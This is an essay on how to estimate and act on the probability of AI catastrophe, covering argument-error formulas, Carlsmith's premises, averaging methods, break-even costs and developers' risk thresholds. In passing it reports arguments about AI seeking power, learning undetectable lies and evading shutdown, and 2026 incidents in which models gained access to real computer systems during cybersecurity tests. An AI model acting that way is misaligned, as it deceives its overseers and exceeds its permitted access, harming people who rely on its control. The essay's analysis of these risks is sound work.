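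P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk report can provide only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Readers have to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it is wrong.

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 0.1%. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The reader's probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

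An error rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on the calculations.

Checking the arithmetic isn't enough, because the model or the underlying theory may be wrong too. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Neither he nor anyone who could have checked his work knew about radioactivity, which helps keep the planet warm.

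### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the safety reports for particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and one analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. Even if the risk given an error were only 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about sixteen times the published limit.

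After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had overlooked survivorship bias. They corrected for this and got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, which put the risk even lower than the flawed report had claimed.

When the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to open, the main fear was black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who studied the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. More usefully, Mangano and his co-author had argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would probably behave in ways that made the cosmic-ray evidence reassuring, and that the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed certain dense stars. If three arguments each have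 a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion.

A flaw in an argument can also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, as happened with strange matter, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

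They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk becomes about one in ten million.

Some extreme estimates, such as those about lotteries, hold even if the argument for them is flawed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* compares a lottery with a billion players to an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. If the election model is flawed, we return to what we believed without it, perhaps 50%. If we have misunderstood the lottery, we still have no reason to think any player is more likely to win than another, so each player's chance stays at one in a billion. How much an extreme estimate should move therefore depends on what we would believe without the argument, which is disputed for AI.

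### Near-certain doom and near-certain safety

The formula also lowers estimates close to 1. Suppose an argument gives AI catastrophe a 99% probability, the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and the risk is otherwise 20%. Then

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.91

Replacing 99% with Yampolskiy's 99.99% raises the result only to 92%. If the risk is 20% when the argument fails, an overall estimate of 99.99% would require the argument's chance of failure to be below 1 in 8,000.

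Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the best-known case for near certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can read a system's goals from those numbers, and because training rewards behaviour, the resulting goals may have little to do with what the engineers intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, after which humans invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superhuman AI with nearly any unintended goal would take the resources people need to live, that people would lose the conflict, and that engineers would get no second attempt.

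They don't claim to know how this would happen. They argue that nobody can predict the path of each molecule when an ice cube falls into hot water, but it is easy to predict that the ice will melt.

Predicting that ice will melt is easy because physicists have a well-tested theory of heat and everyone has seen ice melt. There is nothing comparable for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that several arguments support their case. Three independent obstacles to survival, each 90% likely to be fatal, would make the chance of doom 99.9%. But the obstacles may share an assumption, such as that training produces goals very different from the intended ones. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 20% if it were wrong, the total falls to about 92%, however many obstacles depend on it.

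Yudkowsky has also argued that being wrong about rockets doesn't usually make a rocket fly better than planned. That is a good point about mistakes in an AI company's safety plan, which would probably make disaster more likely. But a mistake in the case for doom would usually mean that the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

People who dismiss the risk face the same calculation. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into AI as they build reliability into jet engines. Suppose the risk is one in a million if this argument is sound. A reader who thinks it is 95% likely to be sound, and puts the risk at 2% if it isn't, should arrive at an overall risk of about 0.1%. To stay near one in a million, she would have to put the chance that the argument is unsound well below 1 in 20,000. The seven XPT forecasters who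 answered 0 allowed no chance that they were wrong.

The 2% needs its own justification. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on the philosophy blog Reflective Altruism, objects to people giving an implausible claim a small but significant probability without new evidence, and then relying on the high stakes to make it matter. The formula makes this easy, because anyone can get 0.1% by multiplying 5% by 2%. A person who thinks the arguments for AI risk are worthless might replace the 2% with one in 100,000 and get a total of about 1.5 in a million. She would then have to defend the one in 100,000 without relying on LeCun's argument.

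### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineers have sometimes calculated that a risk was tiny and then seen enough accidents to check the figure. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. Managers put it at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers at near 1 in 100. Feynman said that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

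*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. Someone who had been 99% sure that the managers were right, and had given the other 1% to the engineers, should have been only about 10% sure of the managers' estimate after the accident. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

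The managers could have come much closer without any new data. If they had allowed a 1% chance that the engineers were right, their estimate would have risen to about 1 in 9,000. A safety officer had also found a base rate of about 1 in 24, from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought special care might reduce this to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that warnings about AI differ only in degree from the warning against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, because the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues also had no large statistical trials to support them. But the difference is large, since the shuttle had already flown 24 times and hot gas had damaged the rocket seals on several of those flights.

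Nuclear engineers did better in a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which used trees of possible failures to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, which at that rate would mean about 0.7 meltdowns. The best-known accidents of the period involved five meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

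Five meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years is one per 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the study's estimate. But a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima, and if they count as one accident, the rate is only four times the estimate. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be 4%, so the evidence against it is moderate. The test is also slightly unfair, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

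An error of four to seven times is small compared with the managers' error of more than a thousand times. The nuclear engineers had failure records for many of the parts, but they were worse at handling a single cause that disabled several safeguards at once, like the water that flooded Fukushima's backup generators.

The same problem limits what we can conclude from estimates for newer designs. The makers of one modern reactor calculate a core-damage rate of about 1 in 2 million per year. If there is a 1% chance that their analysis misses something important, and the rate in that case is the historical 1 in 2,900, the overall rate is about 1 in 250,000, eight times the makers' figure.

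These two cases are famous because things went wrong, so we can't use them to judge how often engineered estimates fail in general. They do suggest that the allowance for error should be much smaller when people have tested the parts of an argument. Most parts of any argument about AI catastrophe are untested.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the most detailed attempt to break AI catastrophe into parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021) considers AI agents that can plan, understand their position in the world and outperform people at important tasks. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming at each step that the earlier ones were true. In 2023 Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do the same.

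| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
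| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's, but their combined probability for the last three was about one-fiftieth of his. They differed most on whether people could stop AI systems that had already begun to do serious damage.

Carlsmith gives reasons for doubt on both sides of that question. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and societies have largely avoided human cloning, so a frightening AI failure might lead to strict controls. But engineers who penalize a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies they can't detect, and governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. These considerations make both 40% and 5% understandable but don't show which is closer to the truth.

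The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their six figures. Such a gap can arise because the table combines many people's answers. Someone who gives one premise a high probability may well give the others high probabilities too, and multiplying the group's figures doesn't account for this. In answer to separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, although over a much longer period.

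In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The estimate is a product of six probabilities, so small increases in several of them can double it. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would have brought it to just over 10%, without changing any of them by more than 12 percentage points. He asks readers to hold all these figures very lightly, and says he gives them mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder to see where people disagree.

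Soares reviewed the report and put the same risk at about 77%. He used only three steps, giving 85% to the first and 95% to each of the others. His total was high partly because he thought Carlsmith had split the argument into too many steps.

### Long chains and long lists

Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

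One surprise doesn't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the method invites a mistake. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Suppose there is an even chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest begins, his chance at each stage looks like 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is

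(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2 ≈ 27%

instead of 2%. In Carlsmith's chain, a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage is probably one in which AI is hard to control, and it takes effort to imagine that world properly before judging the next premise.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, while ten at 98% multiply to 82%. A chain of steps also includes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's premises leave out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to kill, so his total was not meant to cover every danger from AI.

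The same mistakes can make the estimate of doom too high when someone lists what must go right. Soares has argued that disaster has many routes, because humanity survives only if researchers solve the technical problem, companies use the solution and governments prevent reckless projects. If survival requires six conditions and each has a 50% chance of being met, multiplying them gives a 1.6% chance of survival and a 98.4% chance of doom. But the conditions may be linked, since a society that meets one is probably competent enough to meet others. The list may also omit other ways to survive, such as AI progress stalling.

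A person who answers "about 50%" to every hard question will report a 1.6% risk if asked about six steps that are all needed for disaster, and a 98.4% risk if asked about six conditions that are all needed for survival. The difference comes entirely from the format. A sensible check is to estimate the risk both ways and, if the answers disagree, to look for the step that causes the disagreement.

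Experiments confirm that listing pathways changes people's judgements, though not always in the same direction. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Naming the causes reminded them of possibilities they had neglected.

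Telling people the probability of each pathway can have the opposite effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes 13 experiments in which Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found this. In one, some participants read that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Others read how the 58% was divided among seven kinds of flea, at around 8% each, and judged the infection less likely.

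Karmarkar and Kupor thought the small numbers made people come up with reasons why the infection wouldn't happen. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most people still answered near 58%, while a minority gave very low answers. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. The effect disappeared among participants who mentioned the 58% in their explanations.

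A report that lists ten separate routes to AI catastrophe, each with a probability of 1%, may leave some readers thinking that the total risk is about 1%, when it is nearly 10%. Stating the total should help. If readers have to supply the probabilities themselves, Tversky and Koehler's result suggests that the same list could lead them to overestimate the total.

### Which average to use

Suppose someone finds two arguments equally convincing, and one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 0.001%. The ordinary mean is

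(10% + 0.001%) / 2 ≈ 5%

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is

√(0.1 × 0.00001) = 0.001, or 0.1%

The results differ by a factor of fifty. The ordinary mean is the probability that follows from her beliefs, as it was for the forecaster torn between 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues' formula is the same kind of average, weighted by P(A) and P(not A).

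The geometric mean is more useful for combining different people's forecasts. On questions with known answers, the geometric mean of forecasters' odds has tended to score better than the ordinary mean of their probabilities. With the ordinary mean, one alarmed person in a group of ten keeps the average at or above a tenth of their own estimate, however low the other nine estimates are. The geometric mean can fall below that level. But a single forecast of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so one person at the other extreme can distort it just as easily.

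The choice of average matters most in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Alex Bates. It gives a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if someone builds AGI. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. When he asked them directly for the overall risk, their average answer was about 23%. He then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more.

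If one step in such a simulation gets 10%, the product can't exceed 10%, even if every other step gets 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and used the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, as his headline figure.

The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%. Critics pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so 1.6% is too low if the simulated worlds are taken seriously as possibilities.

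The simulation doesn't lower the ordinary mean. When the computer picks each answer independently, the mean of the products should equal the product of the mean answers, which Bates calculated as 9.74%. So the fall from about 10% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The 1.6% is also sensitive to extreme answers. Leaving out the most extreme tenth raised it to about 7%.

Picking the answers independently can also lower the mean estimate when some respondents give low answers throughout and others give high ones. If one respondent gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean of the products is only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the low answers. Bates acknowledges that his method works badly when answers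 are linked in this way.

He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilizations or none. The average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be unsurprising because it had a 50% chance of happening. The average is therefore misleading if we want to know how likely it is that there are no other civilizations. With AI, we want to know how likely a catastrophe is, and a coin toss between a 3% risk and a 33% risk gives an 18% risk.

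Bates's better argument for looking at the whole spread is that different risks may call for different actions. In reply to his critics, he described a house with a 50% chance of fire each year if a careless electrician wired it, or 1% if someone else did. The owner should find out who did the wiring and then either replace it or stop worrying, rather than plan for a medium risk.

But if she has to buy insurance before she can find out, she needs the ordinary mean. With an even chance that Smith did the work, a fair price would reflect a 25.5% risk of fire in the coming year. The geometric mean is about 7%, and an insurer that charged for that risk on many such houses would go bankrupt.

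Bates's survey may also lack the information that would make the spread useful. Two respondents may both say 50% for different reasons. One may think that AI will be either easy or nearly impossible to control, but can't tell which. The other may think that control is a matter of luck, which no research could settle in advance. Research could help the first respondent a great deal and the second hardly at all.

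## When a decision depends on the number

The owner of Bates's house would buy a cheap smoke alarm whether her yearly risk of fire was 1% or 50%. She needs a better estimate only for expensive choices, such as rewiring. Similarly, a government has to narrow its estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe only if the best policy differs between the two ends of the range.

### The break-even probability

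Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of H. A measure that costs C would remove a share r of the risk. The expected loss is pH without the measure, and C + (1 − r)pH with it. The measure lowers the total, and so is worth taking, if

p > C / (rH)

Let H be $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and let r be 10%, so that rH is $10 trillion. A $1 billion measure is worth its cost if p is above 0.01%, and a $50 billion measure is worth its cost if p is above 0.5%. A $10 trillion measure breaks even only if the catastrophe is certain.

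The XPT medians for extinction by AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Both groups should therefore support the $1 billion measure and reject the $10 trillion one. They would disagree about the $50 billion measure, because it is worth $38 billion by the superforecasters' median and $300 billion by the experts'.

Wrongly rejecting the $50 billion measure would cost the government much more than wrongly funding it. If the superforecasters are right, funding it wastes $12 billion. If the experts are right, rejecting it gives up a net benefit of $250 billion. An official who finds the two groups equally credible should use the average, about 1.7%, and fund the measure.

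The cost must cover the same period as the probability. If a measure costs $1 billion every year until 2100 instead of a single payment of $1 billion, the total is about $74 billion, ignoring interest. The break-even probability then rises from 0.01% to 0.74%, and the superforecasters should reject the measure.

The other inputs are as uncertain as p. Nobody has measured how much of the risk any safeguard removes, so r is also a judgement. H leaves out the value of the lives lost. The table shows the effect of lowering r to 1%, and of keeping r at 10% but adding $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, which raises H to $8,100 trillion.

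| Cost of the measure | Break-even p at first | If r is 1% | If H includes lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 0.006% |
| $10 trillion | 100% | never pays | 1.2% |

If r is 1%, both groups should reject the $50 billion measure. If H also includes lives, both should accept it, and they disagree about the $10 trillion measure instead. Including future generations lowers the thresholds much further, until tiny probabilities determine the decision and the arguments about fanaticism apply. Someone who includes lives in H should also include them in C, because a measure that slows AI may delay medicines that would save lives.

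People's views of p and r may also be linked. Someone who thinks superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone probably thinks modest safeguards would hardly help. If she puts p at 95% and r at 0.01%, the $50 billion measure is worth only $9.5 billion to her, a quarter of its value to a superforecaster who accepts an r of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk, which makes r negative, so for them no value of p could justify the cost. Two people can therefore reject the same measure for opposite reasons, and their p(doom) alone would not reveal why.

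### When it pays to wait

The official could try to find out which group is right before deciding. If she could learn this for free and without delay, she would save $12 billion if the superforecasters are right and spend the money as planned if not. With even odds, the information is worth half of that, $6 billion. Economists call this the value of information, and it is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

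By this standard, a question can be worth investigating even for someone who expects to find nothing surprising. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that testing whether AI systems can evade shutdown had little value of information for the sceptics in his 2023 study, who thought a worrying result very unlikely. But such a result would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, above the 0.5% threshold for the $50 billion measure. The measure would then be worth $100 billion, a net gain of $50 billion. A 1% chance of that gain is worth $500 million, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. The worried group would take the measure whatever the tests found, so the tests are worth nothing to them for this decision.

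Information usually takes time, and the danger may arrive first. Suppose the official needs a year to learn who is right, and there is a chance q that by then somebody has built a dangerous system and the measure no longer works. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $119 billion, the average of a $250 billion gain and a $12 billion loss. Waiting has an expected net benefit of

½ × (1 − q) × $250 billion = (1 − q) × $125 billion

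which is higher only if q is below about 5%. The chance of being too late is therefore one more probability that someone has to judge.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard when better information is coming. A town that is unsure whether to flood a valley for a reservoir can wait a year and still flood it, but it can't restore the valley afterwards. People disagree about which choices about AI are irreversible in this way. Money spent on safeguards can't be recovered, and a strict law may be hard to repeal. But nobody can recall a model once its files are on the internet, and extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible loss. A developer who delays a release can still release the model next month, so a short delay keeps more options open than a release does.

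That argument is weaker if competitors carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, warns that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If so, r could be negative for a pause by one careful company but positive for an industry-wide pause. This is a plausible reason for coordination, but a company that would lose money by pausing also has a financial incentive to believe it.

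### How people divide money between disasters

The break-even formula considers one catastrophe at a time, but governments face several possible catastrophes. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested how well people divide a budget among such risks.

The study analysed the choices of 2,072 Americans recruited online. Each participant imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. For each threat, they saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole $100 million on it would reduce that chance. They had to maximise the chance that none of the disasters happened.

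If s is the chance of surviving a threat with no spending, a is the improvement that the whole budget would buy, and v is the share of the budget it receives, the aim is to maximize the product

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Because the chances of surviving each threat multiply, an improvement of a given size helps more against a threat that humanity is less likely to survive. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the second improvement is eight times as large in percentage points. Elga and colleagues proved that the best way to divide money among threats depends on the ratio s/a, with more going to threats for which it is low.

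Participants sensibly gave more to threats that money could reduce a lot, but they paid too little attention to the chance of survival and spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (everything spent on one threat) to about 1.10 (an equal split), the best divisions averaged 0.83, while participants' divisions averaged 1.03.

Describing the threats in terms of survival instead of disaster did not help. Nor did telling people how many times higher the whole budget would make each chance of survival, although this nearly gave them the answer. That version confused many people, and 59% failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

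Splitting a budget evenly between threats is often a mild mistake. Suppose there are two threats, with survival chances of 20% and 40%, and spending a whole $100 million budget on either would add 40 percentage points to its survival chance. The best division is $75 million for the first and $25 million for the second, which gives a 25% chance of surviving both, compared with 24% for an even split.

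We can also learn little from the experiment about the very small risks that superforecasters estimate, because its survival chances ranged from 1% to 99% and many of its disasters were likely. If the risk is 3% from AI and 1% from pandemics, removing one percentage point from either improves the overall chance of survival by almost exactly the same amount, so we only need to compare how much risk each dollar removes. Multiplying the survival chances matters to someone who puts AI catastrophe at 95%. For her, taking one point off the AI risk raises the chance of survival by a fifth, while taking one point off the pandemic risk raises it by only about a hundredth.

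The participants were members of the public spending imaginary money, and Elga and colleagues want someone to repeat the test with policymakers. They suggest showing officials complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that nobody has to multiply in their head.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Many industries that can kill large numbers of people have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below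 one in a million. Between the two limits, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

The risks forecast in the XPT are high by the nuclear standard. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of death is at least as high as the risk of extinction. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, it is about 1 in 20,000 per year, which falls between the two limits. The experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 per year, nearly four times the level at which a British plant becomes unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because the limits apply to one plant and the forecasts to all the AI in the world. More importantly, the forecasters had no failure records like those nuclear engineers work from.

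Even established limits are partly a matter of custom. Regulators accept annual probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion for accidents that kill 1,000 people, depending on the country and industry. Most seem to have copied their limit from elsewhere, and few have worked one out from costs and benefits.

### What AI developers use instead

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks from AI would be intolerable. The companies could define these thresholds by estimates of risk or by a model's capabilities, and the leading developers have mostly chosen capabilities. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI called the limits in its 2023 framework "risk thresholds", although those limits were also defined by capabilities.

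Anthropic's policy, for example, has thresholds that include a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and one that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. When a model crosses a threshold, the policy recommends that the model's developer make a "strong argument" for safety. For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, the argument should be that they won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The table of thresholds doesn't give a probability for "strong" or "substantially".

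The company also publishes risk reports, which rate risk in words. In early 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a rating of "very low" for the alignment risk of another model, Fable 5. Three weeks later, a new risk report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

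A reader can tell that the company has become more worried, but not by how much, because its ratings, like the "fair chance" given to President Kennedy, have no numbers attached. If "very low" means 1 in 10,000 and "low" means 1 in 1,000, the change would justify a $5 billion measure, which breaks even at 0.05% on the first assumptions above. If both ratings mean less than 1 in 10,000, the change would not justify the measure. The August report divides the risk into factors and rates each one, but ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied to give an overall probability.

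A rating is also only as reliable as the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February report, that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues work, welcomes the reports' openness but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself.

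### The case for and against numerical limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk, unlike a limit on abilities, concerns the harm society cares about. A model with worrying abilities may do little damage if criminals can't access it or if their targets have good defences. A single unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently. And setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an estimate it dislikes.

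But a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to change the estimate instead. With so little data, it can produce a low figure that looks rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a separate assessor. For a biological attack, one person would judge how much AI helps with coming up with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on. This makes it harder to aim for a particular overall figure, but multiplying the answers can also introduce the errors that come with long chains of estimates.

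Someone must also decide which risks the limit covers. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced this with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. For AI, nobody has a complete list of hazards. It is also unclear what to count as a company's own contribution to the risk. If each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors will do anyway, all of them may act recklessly because they expect the others to. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument, but when one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

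Koessler and colleagues think the strongest objection to risk limits is that the risk is hard to estimate. As a compromise, they propose that companies choose a risk limit, estimate which abilities would push the risk above it, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities. Until estimates improve, the limit should inform decisions but not settle them, and regulators have a better claim than companies to choose it. This is sensible, but the uncertainty remains. If the estimate that links an ability to a risk is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the threshold for that ability will be in the wrong place, and the error may be hard to notice because the threshold looks precise.

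Researchers have made the most progress with risks that resemble familiar ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the damage a type of cyberattack does with little or no help from AI, based on past cases and intelligence on attackers. Experts then estimate how AI changes each step, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of losses. For example, if criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected loss is $50 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $160 million.

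For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect. For the rest, the researchers experimented with using language models to make the estimates, and one expert checked for implausible answers. Nine people are too few to show that the ranges are right, but researchers could correct them using data from later attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general approach. The method has much less data to use when AI creates a new risk, such as extinction by AI, instead of worsening an old one, because a new risk has no starting rate to adjust.

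### The pauses of 2026

Decisions to slow down in 2026 did not require better estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) opens with the incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems. The company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Because the models might break in again, it could justify this without any view on extinction.

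If such a pause costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 0.1%. A company's decision to pause doesn't show that anyone there thinks the probability is higher than that, because companies also pause to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

Anthropic's policy also uses no percentage in its rule for longer delays. If the company has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy makes further commitments for when the company can be confident that other developers are following its industry-wide safety recommendations. In cases outside these commitments, the company says it would strongly consider pausing.

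A worldwide halt, which Soares wants, would cost so much that whether it is worthwhile can depend on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a halt costs $10 trillion and removes 90% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a $100 trillion loss. The halt breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Soares's estimate of more than 50% is well above that threshold, Hubinger's "above 10%" is close to it, and both XPT medians are far below it.

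If H includes 8 billion lives at $1 million each, the break-even probability drops to 0.14%, and a halt would be justified even at the superforecasters' median. But if the halt also delays medicines that would have saved 50 million people, its cost rises to $60 trillion and the break-even probability to 0.8%, which is again between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. So people who argue about a halt need to discuss what it would cost and whether it would work as carefully as they discuss p(doom).

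### What a useful estimate should state

An official can't use "10%" in any of these calculations without knowing which event it refers to, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everybody have different values of H. The estimate also needs an end date, or nobody can compare it with a cost per year.

Forecasters often don't say what policy they are assuming. The p in the break-even formula is the probability without the measure, but a forecaster may expect the government to act. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% without safeguards and 5% with them, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the government will adopt them. Her overall estimate will be 6%. If the safeguards are worth adopting only when the risk without them is above 8%, a minister who relies on her estimate will reject them, and the risk will then be 10%.

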